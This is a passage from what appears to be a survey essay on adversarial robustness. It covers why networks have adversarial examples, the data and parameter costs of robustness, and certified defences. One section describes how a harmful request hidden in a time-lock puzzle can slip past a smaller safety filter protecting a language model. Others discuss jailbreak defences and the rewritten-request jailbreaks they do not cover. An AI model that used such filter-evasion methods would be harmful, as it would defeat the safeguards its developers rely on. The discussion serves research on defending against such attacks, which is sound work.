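In their main experiment, they took a picture of, say, a dog, picked a class at random, such as "cat", and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network classify it as a cat. Then they changed the picture's label to "cat". To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled. They trained a new network on it from scratch and tested that network on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

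The new network classified 63.3% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. This suggests that the perturbations contained information that applies to real pictures, and were not just meaningless glitches of one particular network. In a harder version of the experiment, all pictures of the same class got the same wrong label, so the visible shape consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still scored 43.7%.

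They also built a training set that kept only the features an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on this set, without any attacks, produced a fairly robust network. When they built the set from an ordinary network's features instead, the network trained on it was accurate but had almost no robustness.

The relabelling experiment is strong evidence that many adversarial examples work this way, but it doesn't cover all of them. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite attacks by Preetum Nakkiran from which a new network can't learn anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs and treats them as a separate kind of adversarial example.

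On this account, networks will stay vulnerable as long as training rewards every signal that predicts the label. Making them robust means giving up some of those signals, which would explain why robust models are less accurate on unaltered images. Robustness may still be possible, since people seem to manage without the fragile signals. But developers would have to build the human idea of a "small" change into training, because the data alone don't contain it.

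### High-dimensional geometry

According to another group of explanations, any classifier that makes a few errors will have them close to almost every input, simply because images have so many dimensions. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied this with an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018). The classifier has to tell which of two spheres a point is on. The spheres are in 500 dimensions and have the same centre, with radii of 1 and 1.3.

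They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. An attack still found errors by moving points along the sphere, which never changed the correct answer. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error was 0.18. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues then proved a limit for this task. If a classifier has accuracy $p$ on the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance $d(E)$ to its nearest error satisfies

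$$d(E) \leq O\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The reason is that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies near its equator. The best way to keep errors away from other points is to gather them in a cap around one pole, but a cap that holds even 1% of the surface reaches nearly to the equator.

The formula makes robustness look very hard to achieve. Leaving out the constant factor, it allows an average distance of about 0.10 at 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions and about 0.21 at 99.9999%, so cutting the error rate by a factor of 10,000 only doubles the distance. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extends this kind of argument from spheres to images with pixel values between 0 and 1, and its bounds also hold for any shape of boundary between classes.

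The theorem does not apply to a network that makes no errors. When the researchers trained a simpler network, whose structure suited the spheres, on unlimited fresh data, it learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples.

Real images are also much less evenly spread than points on a sphere. For the MNIST digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the data and lies at an average distance of 6.59. The errors of an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate lay at an average distance of 1.3. Geometry would therefore allow about five times that distance without any gain in accuracy. They added that even if a similar theorem held for real images, it would mean only that robustness required better generalisation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, likewise presents the sphere result as a warning about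 geometry that is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

Human vision also suggests that photographs are not spread out like points on a sphere. The theorem covers every possible classifier, including a person, and people mislabel a few photographs in a hundred. If photographs were spread out that way, almost every one would be a tiny change away from a picture that people get wrong, and that doesn't seem to be the case.

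### Concepts that share dimensions

A newer explanation looks at how networks store information. A network often represents more concepts than it has dimensions to put them in, so their directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. Suppose five concepts share a flat plane, with their directions 72 degrees apart. Turning one concept fully on then adds $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$ to the reading of each neighbour. With concept directions $\mathbf{v}_i$ of length 1 and strengths $a_i$, the reading of concept $j$ is

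$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\, (\mathbf{v}_j \cdot \mathbf{v}_i) .$$

The sum is interference, which stays small on natural inputs because few concepts are active at once. An attacker can make it large by slightly activating many concepts in a combination that never occurs naturally.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small networks where they controlled the overlap. The best attack they derived from the geometry closely matched the one PGD found, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match and a random direction scores 0). When the network had a separate dimension for every class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Only 5% of attacks transferred between separately trained networks when the networks' concepts were arranged differently, but 98% did when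 correlations in the data had led to the same arrangement.

The evidence from more realistic image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues squeezed the last layer of a vision transformer, a common type of image network, and checked whether overlap between classes predicted attacks' side effects on other classes. The correlation was 0.89 when CIFAR-10's ten classes had to fit into two dimensions, but only 0.16 when they had ten. Strong weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small, raised the correlation again by making the network use fewer dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but isn't necessary for them.

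Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In their toy models, changing superposition changed robustness, and vice versa. In a standard image network, they showed only that adversarial training changes superposition. If they are right, a robust network needs either more dimensions per concept or a way to keep the important concepts separate. Either would take extra resources, but no theorem shows that the amount would be prohibitive.

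### How much of image space a network calls "cat"

Salvatore and colleagues offer the most ambitious recent explanation. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs it assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. For "cat", this includes photographs of cats and anything else the network is equally sure is a cat.

To sample this set, they start from an image of pure random noise. They repeatedly adjust it in the direction that raises the network's confidence in "cat", clip any value that leaves the permitted range, and stop once confidence passes 90%. Many random starts give many samples. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples spread across, using the participation ratio

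$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$-th principal direction. If all the variance lies in one direction, the ratio is 1. If it is spread equally over all 3,072 directions of a CIFAR-10 picture, the ratio is 3,072.

An ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy and no robustness scored about 3,060, while natural images of a class scored about 10. The network's score means that the images it confidently classified as cats varied in nearly every possible way, and most looked like noise. A second measure, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave about 20 for natural images and at least 500 for the network. The paper's headline comparison of 3,060 with about 20 mixes the two measures. On full-sized photographs, a standard network's manifold spanned more than 130,000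 of 150,528 dimensions. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, gave similar results, and a prompt of random letters had about as large a manifold as "a photo of a bedroom".

Salvatore and colleagues call this exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They think it explains adversarial examples: if the "cat" set fills almost the whole space, every picture of a dog is close to it. Their toy model replaces the set with an ellipsoid of $d$ dimensions placed at random in a space of $D$ dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

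$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R_{\text{eff}}\right\}^2 ,$$

where $R_{\text{eff}}$ is an average radius. With $D = 3{,}072$, the squared distance is about 500 for an ellipsoid of few dimensions and about 50 for one of full dimension. Two random points in the space are 512 apart on the same scale.

The toy model gets the direction of the effect right, but its numbers don't explain real attacks. Attacks are usually limited to changing each value in a picture by at most 8/255. Changing all 3,072 values by that much moves the picture a squared distance of only about 3, so even a squared distance of 50 is far beyond the usual limit.

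The more important evidence comes from 18 real networks with different levels of robustness. The explanation predicts that more robust networks should have manifolds of lower dimension, and that random images should lie farther from them. Both predictions held, although nobody had trained the networks to reduce this dimension. The squared distance from a random image was about 600 for the manifolds of lowest dimension and fell towards zero for the highest. The most robust networks had a participation ratio, a measure of dimension, of about 250, which is roughly 25 times that of natural images. The ratio was lower for a few classes, such as deer (80) and dogs (133) in one network, and the samples generated from noise for these classes began to look like deer and dogs. Salvatore and colleagues infer that networks can't become robust until the gap in dimension between their manifolds and natural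 images closes.

That conclusion is plausible but goes beyond the evidence, for three reasons. First, the samples start as noise, which varies in every dimension, and the search stops as soon as it succeeds. If a network needs only a small change to reach the threshold, its samples will still be mostly noise, so dimension and distance partly measure the same thing. Second, ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident in test pictures they get right, while robust ones are typically 60% to 70% confident, so the 90% threshold leaves out most of what a robust network would classify as a cat. Third, a robust network has to keep classifying a cat picture as a cat after any small change, in all 3,072 directions. Its "cat" set should be thin in most directions, but it can't be literally 20-dimensional.

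The case for a causal link would be much stronger if networks trained directly to have low-dimensional manifolds became robust without adversarial training. Salvatore and colleagues think new training methods could reduce the dimension. Their theory is optimistic in one sense, because it gives researchers a specific quantity to work on, and human vision suggests that the target is reachable.

### Robustness can require more data

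The remaining results are theorems about what robustness costs. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, assume two classes of points in $d$ dimensions, each a round Gaussian cloud, with the two centres opposite each other. They set the amount of noise so that a single example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. They then prove that the number of examples $n$ needed for a robust classifier satisfies

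$$\frac{c}{\log d} \;\leq\; \frac{n}{\epsilon^2 \sqrt{d}} \;\leq\; c'$$

for constants $c$ and $c'$. With a fixed budget, robustness thus takes roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as much data. For $d = 3{,}072$ that is a factor of about 55, leaving aside the constants and the logarithm. The lower bound holds for every learning algorithm, so no clever training method can get around it.

The result depends heavily on the data, however. In a second model, each coordinate is either +1 or −1, much like the pixels in MNIST digits, which are nearly all black or white. Linear classifiers again need much more data to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every value to +1 or −1 needs no more data than it would without an attack, because the rounding removes the attacker's changes.

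Schmidt and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 learned to classify essentially all its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of new ones, as a shortage of training data would produce. Extra real and synthetic images account for much of the progress after 2018, which also supports the data shortage explanation.

The theorem implies that robust learning needs more data, but it doesn't rule out a solution. It also assumes that the learner has no prior knowledge of where the two centres are. People have years of visual experience before they see a new kind of animal, and a network trained on other images first has a similar advantage.

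### Accuracy against robustness

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs an example in which more data would not help. Each input has one strong feature that agrees with the label, say, 95% of the time, and many weak features that each lean very slightly towards the correct label. Averaging the weak features gives more than 99% accuracy. But if an attacker shifts every weak feature by twice its lean, the average indicates the wrong class. A shift that small cannot flip the strong feature.

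Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ on this task has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

With $p = 0.95$, the limit is $19\delta$, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate on clean inputs can be at most 76% accurate under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate both on clean inputs and under attack.

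For data of that kind, this limit holds even with infinite data and computing power. It rules out a classifier that is robust and also has the last few points of accuracy, but allows one that is 95% accurate with or without an attack, which would count as a solution by most standards. The limit disappears if the strong feature is always right, and Ilyas and colleagues describe a task in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists but ordinary training doesn't find it.

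Tsipras and colleagues discuss humans as the obvious counterexample. They reply that people score below the best networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks use fragile features that people ignore. This is a fair reply, but it also implies that the theorem gives little reason to doubt that a human-level solution is possible. If people use only the strong feature, a network could do the same.

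The current gap is much larger than this trade-off requires. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into two parts: pictures the model gets wrong even without an attack, and pictures it gets right that lie too close to a decision boundary. The CIFAR-10 record holder gets 26.3% of pictures wrong under attack, of which about 6.3 points are ordinary errors and 20 points are boundary errors. A person would classify most of the pictures in that second group correctly, so the boundary errors reflect a failure to find a good classifier, and no known property of the data makes them unavoidable.

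### A minimum number of parameters

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) connects robustness with network size. It measures robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. A smooth function has a small constant, so a small change to the input can't change its output much.

Their theorem concerns a model with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ training examples in $d$ dimensions more closely than the noise in the labels should allow. Up to constants and logarithmic factors,

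$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} ,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise level and $\tau$ is how far the training error falls below it. Simply fitting the data takes about $n$ parameters. Fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$. With only $n$ parameters in 3,072 dimensions, the function must be about 55 times steeper than with $nd$.

The proof starts from the fact that in many high-dimensional distributions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere. A given smooth function is therefore extremely unlikely to fit $n$ noisy labels, with a probability of at most around $e^{-nd/L^2}$ for Lipschitz constant $L$. A model family with $p$ parameters contains roughly $e^{p}$ distinct functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

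Bubeck and Sellke also made a rough estimate for ImageNet, which has 14 million images of about 200,000 numbers each, though they called the estimate highly speculative. They guessed that the effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude lower than 200,000, which gives a requirement of 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robust ImageNet networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion, so perhaps they were too small. But the estimate depends on the guessed dimension. The same paper cites a measurement of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, which would lower the requirement to around 0.6 billion parameters, and networks of the time already met that.

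*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption about the distribution, known as isoperimetry, and finds that a number of parameters proportional to $n$ may be enough. The general lower bound on the Lipschitz constant then grows only as $n^{1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Even in 20 dimensions, 14 million examples would raise this bound by a factor of just 2.3.

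Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee robustness either, because the law is about fitting the training data and doesn't directly cover new pictures. Bubeck and Sellke left the connection between the two open, but More, Das and colleagues (2026) have since linked them mathematically in *Does Order Matter*. They find that the general bound keeps the same order when they consider all smooth functions, and depends on the size of the attack when they consider only functions with a low training error.

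Like the data requirement, this law allows for robustness but raises the resources needed to achieve it. Human vision is consistent with the law, since a brain has on the order of 100 trillion synapses. Whether larger networks become more robust in practice has to be measured.

### Hardness results from cryptography

Even if a robust classifier exists and there is enough data to identify it, finding it could take an infeasible amount of computation. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, constructed a task of this kind. A simple linear classifier learns the task easily but isn't robust. A robust classifier exists, and an algorithm with unlimited time could find it from a modest number of examples. But no efficient algorithm can find it if it belongs to the broad class of statistical query algorithms, which learn from averages over the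 data.

Later that year, with Yin Tat Lee, they built a task that no efficient algorithm can learn to do robustly if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. The task hides the robust signal in data that looks random to anyone without the key, so learning to use the signal would amount to breaking the cipher.

These theorems show that robust learning can be intractable in general, so no method can work for every conceivable task. They don't show that recognising cats is such a task. People couldn't learn to read a hidden cipher from examples either, but they learn to recognise cats more robustly than any network has. A good solution for natural images is therefore physically possible, although human vision took a very long time to evolve.

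Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved a related result about filters for language models in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Many developers block harmful prompts with a small filter that uses much less computing power than the model it protects. An attacker can exploit this difference by hiding a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device that takes a known minimum amount of work to open. The large model has enough computing power to solve the puzzle, but the filter doesn't. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are language models for which no such filter can tell these prompts from harmless ones. The researchers also describe a setting in which filtering the outputs is intractable.

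The theorem proves only that some such models exist, and it applies only to filters that are separate from the model and weaker than it. A developer can try to avoid this limit by giving the filter as much computing power as the model, by monitoring the model's internal calculations, or by training the model itself to refuse once it has read the hidden request. All of these take more resources than a small filter.

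Here the comparison with people supports the theorem. A prison censor with five minutes per letter can't read a message in a cipher that takes a week to break. The censor can hold back every letter that looks like a cipher, including some innocent ones, but this doesn't work if the cipher looks like an ordinary letter.

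## Defences that come with a proof

No efficient method can make every conceivable task robust, but it can still be possible to prove that a particular network is robust on a particular picture. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) presents such proofs as a way to end the cycle in which new attacks break each new defence. If a correct proof rules out every harmful change within the perturbation budget, even the cleverest search won't find one, and attackers have to look for something the threat model leaves out.

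### Randomized smoothing

Large networks are very hard to analyse mathematically. Randomized smoothing avoids the problem by proving something about a vote among the network's answers.

The method adds random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every number in a picture $x$, and repeats this many times. The base network $f$ classifies each noisy copy, and the smoothed classifier $g$ returns the most common answer:

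$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \, \mathbb{P}\left(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\right), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to count its votes. A standard statistical bound then gives a value $\underline{p_A}$ that the winner's true vote share exceeds with 99.9% confidence. If $\underline{p_A}$ is above one half, no change with an $L_2$ size below

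$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$$

can alter the result of the vote.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, and the classifier labels 90,000 of the 100,000 copies "panda". The lower bound on the vote share is about 0.897, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.897) \approx 1.265$, so the safe radius is about 0.63. On a full-sized ImageNet photograph, an attacker confined to that radius could change a single colour value by 161 of its 255 steps, or all 150,528 values by less than half a step each.

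The proof works because moving the picture also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the move is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily and most of the votes can't change. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst possible base network has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change $\delta$. Even then, the winner keeps a vote share of at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A}) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

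In the panda example, a change of size 0.3 leaves at least 75% of the votes in place, and the guaranteed share falls to 50% at the safe radius. For any change larger than that radius, some base network with the same vote shares would give a different answer, so a bigger guarantee requires knowing more about the network.

Certifying a larger radius requires more noise, which makes pictures harder to recognise. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies certifies a radius of only about $3.8\sigma$. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a 2019 graphics card. Classifying a picture with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of pictures, and an attacker may be able to make it abstain more often.

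### Analysing the network itself

Bound propagation follows a range of inputs through the network. If every pixel may vary by 8/255, each has a lowest and highest value, and simple arithmetic gives a lowest and highest value for every unit in the first layer, then the second, and so on. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest, no change within that range can alter the network's answer.

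These ranges grow too wide. Suppose two units both copy the same input, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a third subtracts one from the other. The true answer is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2, because it ignores the fact that the two units are always equal. Over many layers, the extra width can make the bounds useless.

Certified training reduces the slack by training the network to have tight bounds. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) report in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that the resulting networks generally do far worse on clean data. When they tuned the competing methods equally carefully, they also found that recent advances were much smaller than earlier papers had suggested, especially for larger perturbations.

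Complete verification removes the slack by splitting the problem into cases. Many networks use units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. When the bounds don't show which of these a unit will do, the verifier treats the two cases separately and gets tighter bounds for each. Thirty undecided units can produce a billion cases, and the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. In 2019 no exact method had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations. Modern verifiers use graphics processors and linear bounds that track some of the dependence between units. One such verifier, α,β-CROWN, won the 2026 verification competition. But Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem.

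A third approach builds a network that is easy to certify. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses only operations that never increase the distance between two inputs. A small change to the picture can then cause only a small change in the scores, and the winning class's lead gives the safe radius directly. This needs neither sampling nor case-splitting, but it rules out many standard components. Attention, the central operation in language models, has no straightforward bound on how much it can increase the distance between inputs.

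### Certified accuracy since 2019

Smoothing needs a base network that recognises noisy pictures, and ordinary networks do this badly. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy pictures and certified 49% of ImageNet test pictures at an $L_2$ radius of 0.5. Better training had raised this to 57% by 2022. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues put an off-the-shelf diffusion model in front of an off-the-shelf classifier, a method they say "requires no new technical ideas". Diffusion models learn to remove noise, so the classifier receives a cleaned-up copy of the picture. The proof still applies, because the two networks together count as one base network. The method raised certified accuracy to 71.1%.

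Later work refined this approach. *DensePure* (2022) cleaned each noisy copy 40 times with different random draws and took a vote among the results. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) used the diffusion model itself to classify. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) searched for noise that the diffusion model removes badly and trained the classifier on the results. The table gives certified accuracy at two $L_2$ radii, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Dashes mark combinations without a comparable result.

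| Year | Method | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Smoothing, trained on noisy pictures | 49% | 37% | 43% | 22% |
| 2022 | Diffusion model cleans each copy once | 71.1% | 54.3% | 65.5% | 35.5% |
| 2022 | Repeated cleaning and voting | 77.8% | 67.0% | 64.6% | 37.4% |
| 2024 | Diffusion model as classifier | – | – | 70.7% | 38.2% |
| 2025 | Training on badly cleaned pictures | 74% | 64% | 62.8% | 46.6% |
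| 2026 | Distance-preserving network, no sampling | – | 22.4% | – | – |

On ImageNet, the best figures at both radii date from 2022. The 2025 figures come from only 100 images, so they have a margin of error of about nine points either way and don't show that accuracy fell. Accuracy at larger radii has improved more recently. On ImageNet at radius 3.0, it rose from 12% in 2019 to 25.8% in 2022 and 29% in 2025. On CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0, it rose seven points in six years, from 39.6% in 2019, with a smoothing method that used adversarial training, to 46.6% in 2025.

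*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives the radii for two of the *DensePure* results as 0.5/255 and 1.5/255, but the correct values are 0.5 and 1.5. The essay's claim that such changes can be invisible still holds, because a change of size 1.5 spread evenly over an ImageNet picture moves each colour value by about one step on the 0–255 scale.

Some of the progress came from using more computation per picture. At the 2019 rate, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, according to *RRISE* (2026). *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reports that a reduced version of the repeated-cleaning method, with five votes instead of 40, took 52 minutes per picture. At that speed, the full set would take about five GPU-years. The reduced version's accuracy was also much lower, at 64.6% for radius 0.5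 and 38.4% for radius 1.0. A single network trained to handle noise directly matched that accuracy at radius 0.5 and beat it at radius 1.0, taking under two minutes per picture.

*RRISE* reduces the computation further by training a second network to predict the vote, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes proxy certificates that take little compute and have marginal guarantees. A marginal guarantee holds on average over inputs, not for each one, so it is weaker when an attacker chooses the input.

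The distance-preserving networks lag well behind smoothing on ImageNet, but their certificates are exact and take little compute. Hu and colleagues certified 81.7% of CIFAR-10 pictures at an $L_2$ radius of 36/255 (0.14) and 55.8% at 108/255 (0.42). On ImageNet they reached 41.2% at 0.14. Their networks also improve with size. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, at radius 1.0, each doubling of the parameter count through wider layers added 1.6 to 2.0 points, and certified accuracy reached 30.0% at a billion parameters. At that rate, reaching 70% would take more than a million times as many parameters, so size alone won't be enough.

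Certified accuracy is also lower than the accuracy measured in tests. On CIFAR-10 with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, the best measured accuracy is about 85% and the best certified accuracy is 70.7%. The gap is wider for the $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 used in the main ranking. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reported 41.78% certified accuracy, while the measured record reached 71% that year. An $L_2$ certificate would need a radius of 1.74 to cover every change within this $L_\infty$ budget.

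### What a certificate leaves out

Even the largest radii in these papers are small compared with changes that would not confuse a person. A white sticker of 10 by 10 pixels on a black part of an ImageNet picture covers only 0.2% of the picture, but it is a change of size 17.3. Rotating a picture slightly can also change it by far more than any certified radius.

Researchers can prove robustness to other kinds of change. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes versions of smoothing that use differently shaped noise and certify differently shaped regions. But someone first has to think of each kind of change and describe it mathematically. Increasing robustness to one kind can also reduce robustness to another, so separate certificates may be hard to combine in one network.

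A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, which is no help if the answer is wrong. It usually describes an idealised network, because most verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues explain that rounding can decide whether a borderline input counts as a valid counterexample, and that even under their stricter 2026 rules, the verdict in such cases depends on the software that runs the network. Verifiers can have bugs too, and the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong result and awards 10 for a right one.

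### Certificates for language models

Attacks on language models have no natural perturbation budget, so certificates cover an easily defined set of prompts, such as all prompts that differ from a given prompt in a few places.

SmoothLLM, the first of these defences to offer a formal certificate against jailbreaks, randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once at least $k$ of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this rarely holds in practice, because success rates decline gradually as more characters change. It assumes instead that attacks fail with at least a certain probability, and estimates that probability from two known types of attack. The resulting guarantees are more realistic, but they depend on future attacks behaving like those two, which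 is the kind of assumption a proof was supposed to remove.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this assumption by limiting how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the attacker can change. The method makes many copies of the prompt, deletes random parts of each, and takes a vote across them. On Llama-3, an open model from Meta, it cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2% and kept 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless requests.

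Suppose, as a simplified example, that each copy keeps 20 random tokens from a 100-token prompt. If the attacker changes two tokens, about 36% of copies contain at least one of them, so the attacker cannot overturn a 90% majority. If the attacker changes five, 68% of copies contain at least one, and even a unanimous vote is not guaranteed to hold. Keeping only five tokens per copy would restore the guarantee, but the model would then have to judge a request from a twentieth of its text. Cheng and colleagues train the model to cope with missing text, which reduces this trade-off but does not remove it.

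Many jailbreaks rewrite the whole request, for example as a story or in another language, so a certificate that covers changes to only a few tokens does not apply to them. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to extend certificates to whole conversations, where an attacker has even more freedom. The 1.2% figure is useful evidence about the attacks that Cheng and colleagues tried, but the proof covers very little of what real attackers do.

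### Proof as a route to a general solution

The best argument for relying on proofs is that smoothing turns robustness into a more ordinary problem. Cohen and colleagues point out that the base network only has to classify noisy pictures well, and machine learning is good at such tasks. This is why certified accuracy on ImageNet could rise by 14 percentage points when better image generators became available, without any new mathematics. Further gains of this kind are plausible.

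Progress of this kind makes it easier to prove a statement about a network, but someone still has to write the statement. Engineers can do this for a small network that advises a drone on avoiding collisions, because its inputs are a few physical quantities and they can say which advice would be dangerous. Nobody has written such a statement for "every picture a person would still call a stop sign" or "every way of asking for help with a weapon". Faster computers and AI-written proofs don't supply one, and a network trained to recognise such cases would itself be open to attack.

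Proofs will therefore probably secure some narrow components well before they secure a general-purpose model, if they ever secure one. For AI agents, proving properties of the surrounding software, such as which actions it permits, may be more practical, because those rules can be exact even when the model's behaviour is not.

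## Whether scale and capability bring robustness

Larger models, more data and more computing power eventually solved several problems that had resisted years of AI research. They might also solve the problem of adversarial examples. If adversarial examples are a symptom of immature models, better models will have fewer of them, and nobody will need a special defence or a proof of robustness. According to FAR.AI's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, people in AI safety have often assumed that this would happen.

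The essay proposes measuring and comparing how fast robustness and capability improve with scale. If robustness improves more slowly, the gap between them widens as models grow. If both improve at the same rate, the gap stays the same, and if robustness improves faster, the gap eventually closes.

How gains in robustness compare with gains in clean accuracy can depend on the units. Between 2018 and 2024, the error rate of the record CIFAR-10 model fell from 56% to 26% under attack and from 13% to 6% on clean images. Both error rates roughly halved, so in relative terms robustness kept pace. In percentage points, it improved more than four times as much as clean accuracy. Neither comparison includes the resources the improvement required, which matter most for predicting whether it can continue.

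### The price of robustness on CIFAR-10

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how a model's performance changes with its size and its training data. Bartoldson and colleagues produced the first detailed ones for adversarial training. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality. With perfectly realistic pictures, their formula for the test error $L$ (a measure that mixes clean and attacked performance) is

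$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E ,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training pictures, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The last term, $E$, is the error that would remain with an infinite network and infinite data. Less realistic pictures raise both $B$ and $E$. The formula implies that a developer with 100 times more compute should make the network and the dataset each about ten times larger.

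The laws worked well at the scale of the experiments. They indicated that the previous record-holding network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with less than a third of its parameters, trained on more images with the same compute, beat it by about one percentage point.

Predictions for larger scales are discouraging. Even with unlimited data, reaching human accuracy on attacked images would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, about a billion times as many as the record model needed. That many operations would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of 2024. If training compute grew tenfold every year, it would take nine years to reach that level.

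The exact figure is unreliable. The largest runs behind the fit took about $2.5 \times 10^{20}$ operations, so the estimate extrapolates by a factor of four billion, and a small error in an exponent would change it enormously. The estimate also assumes that training methods stay the same. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that further progress needs better algorithms and architectures, and the estimate supports that conclusion even if it is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

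Scale can still improve robustness substantially where researchers have used little of it. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes AdvXL, a 2024 project that adversarially trained a network with about a billion parameters on some 5 billion examples. The network reached 71% robust accuracy on ImageNet at a perturbation budget of 4/255, more than ten percentage points above earlier work.

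The CIFAR-10 laws also predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, close to the team's estimate of human accuracy. For that estimate, three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the record model. The human average of 90.46% assumes that people would have got all the other test pictures right. The researchers classed 727 of the pictures as invalid because the original label no longer fitted. In 39% of these, the attack had made the picture look so much like something else that most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

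Removing the invalid pictures raised the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human score from 90.46% to 96.46%. The gap stayed at about 17 points. Invalid pictures can therefore explain why nobody will score 100% on this benchmark, but not why networks do worse than people.

### A trend line that reaches zero

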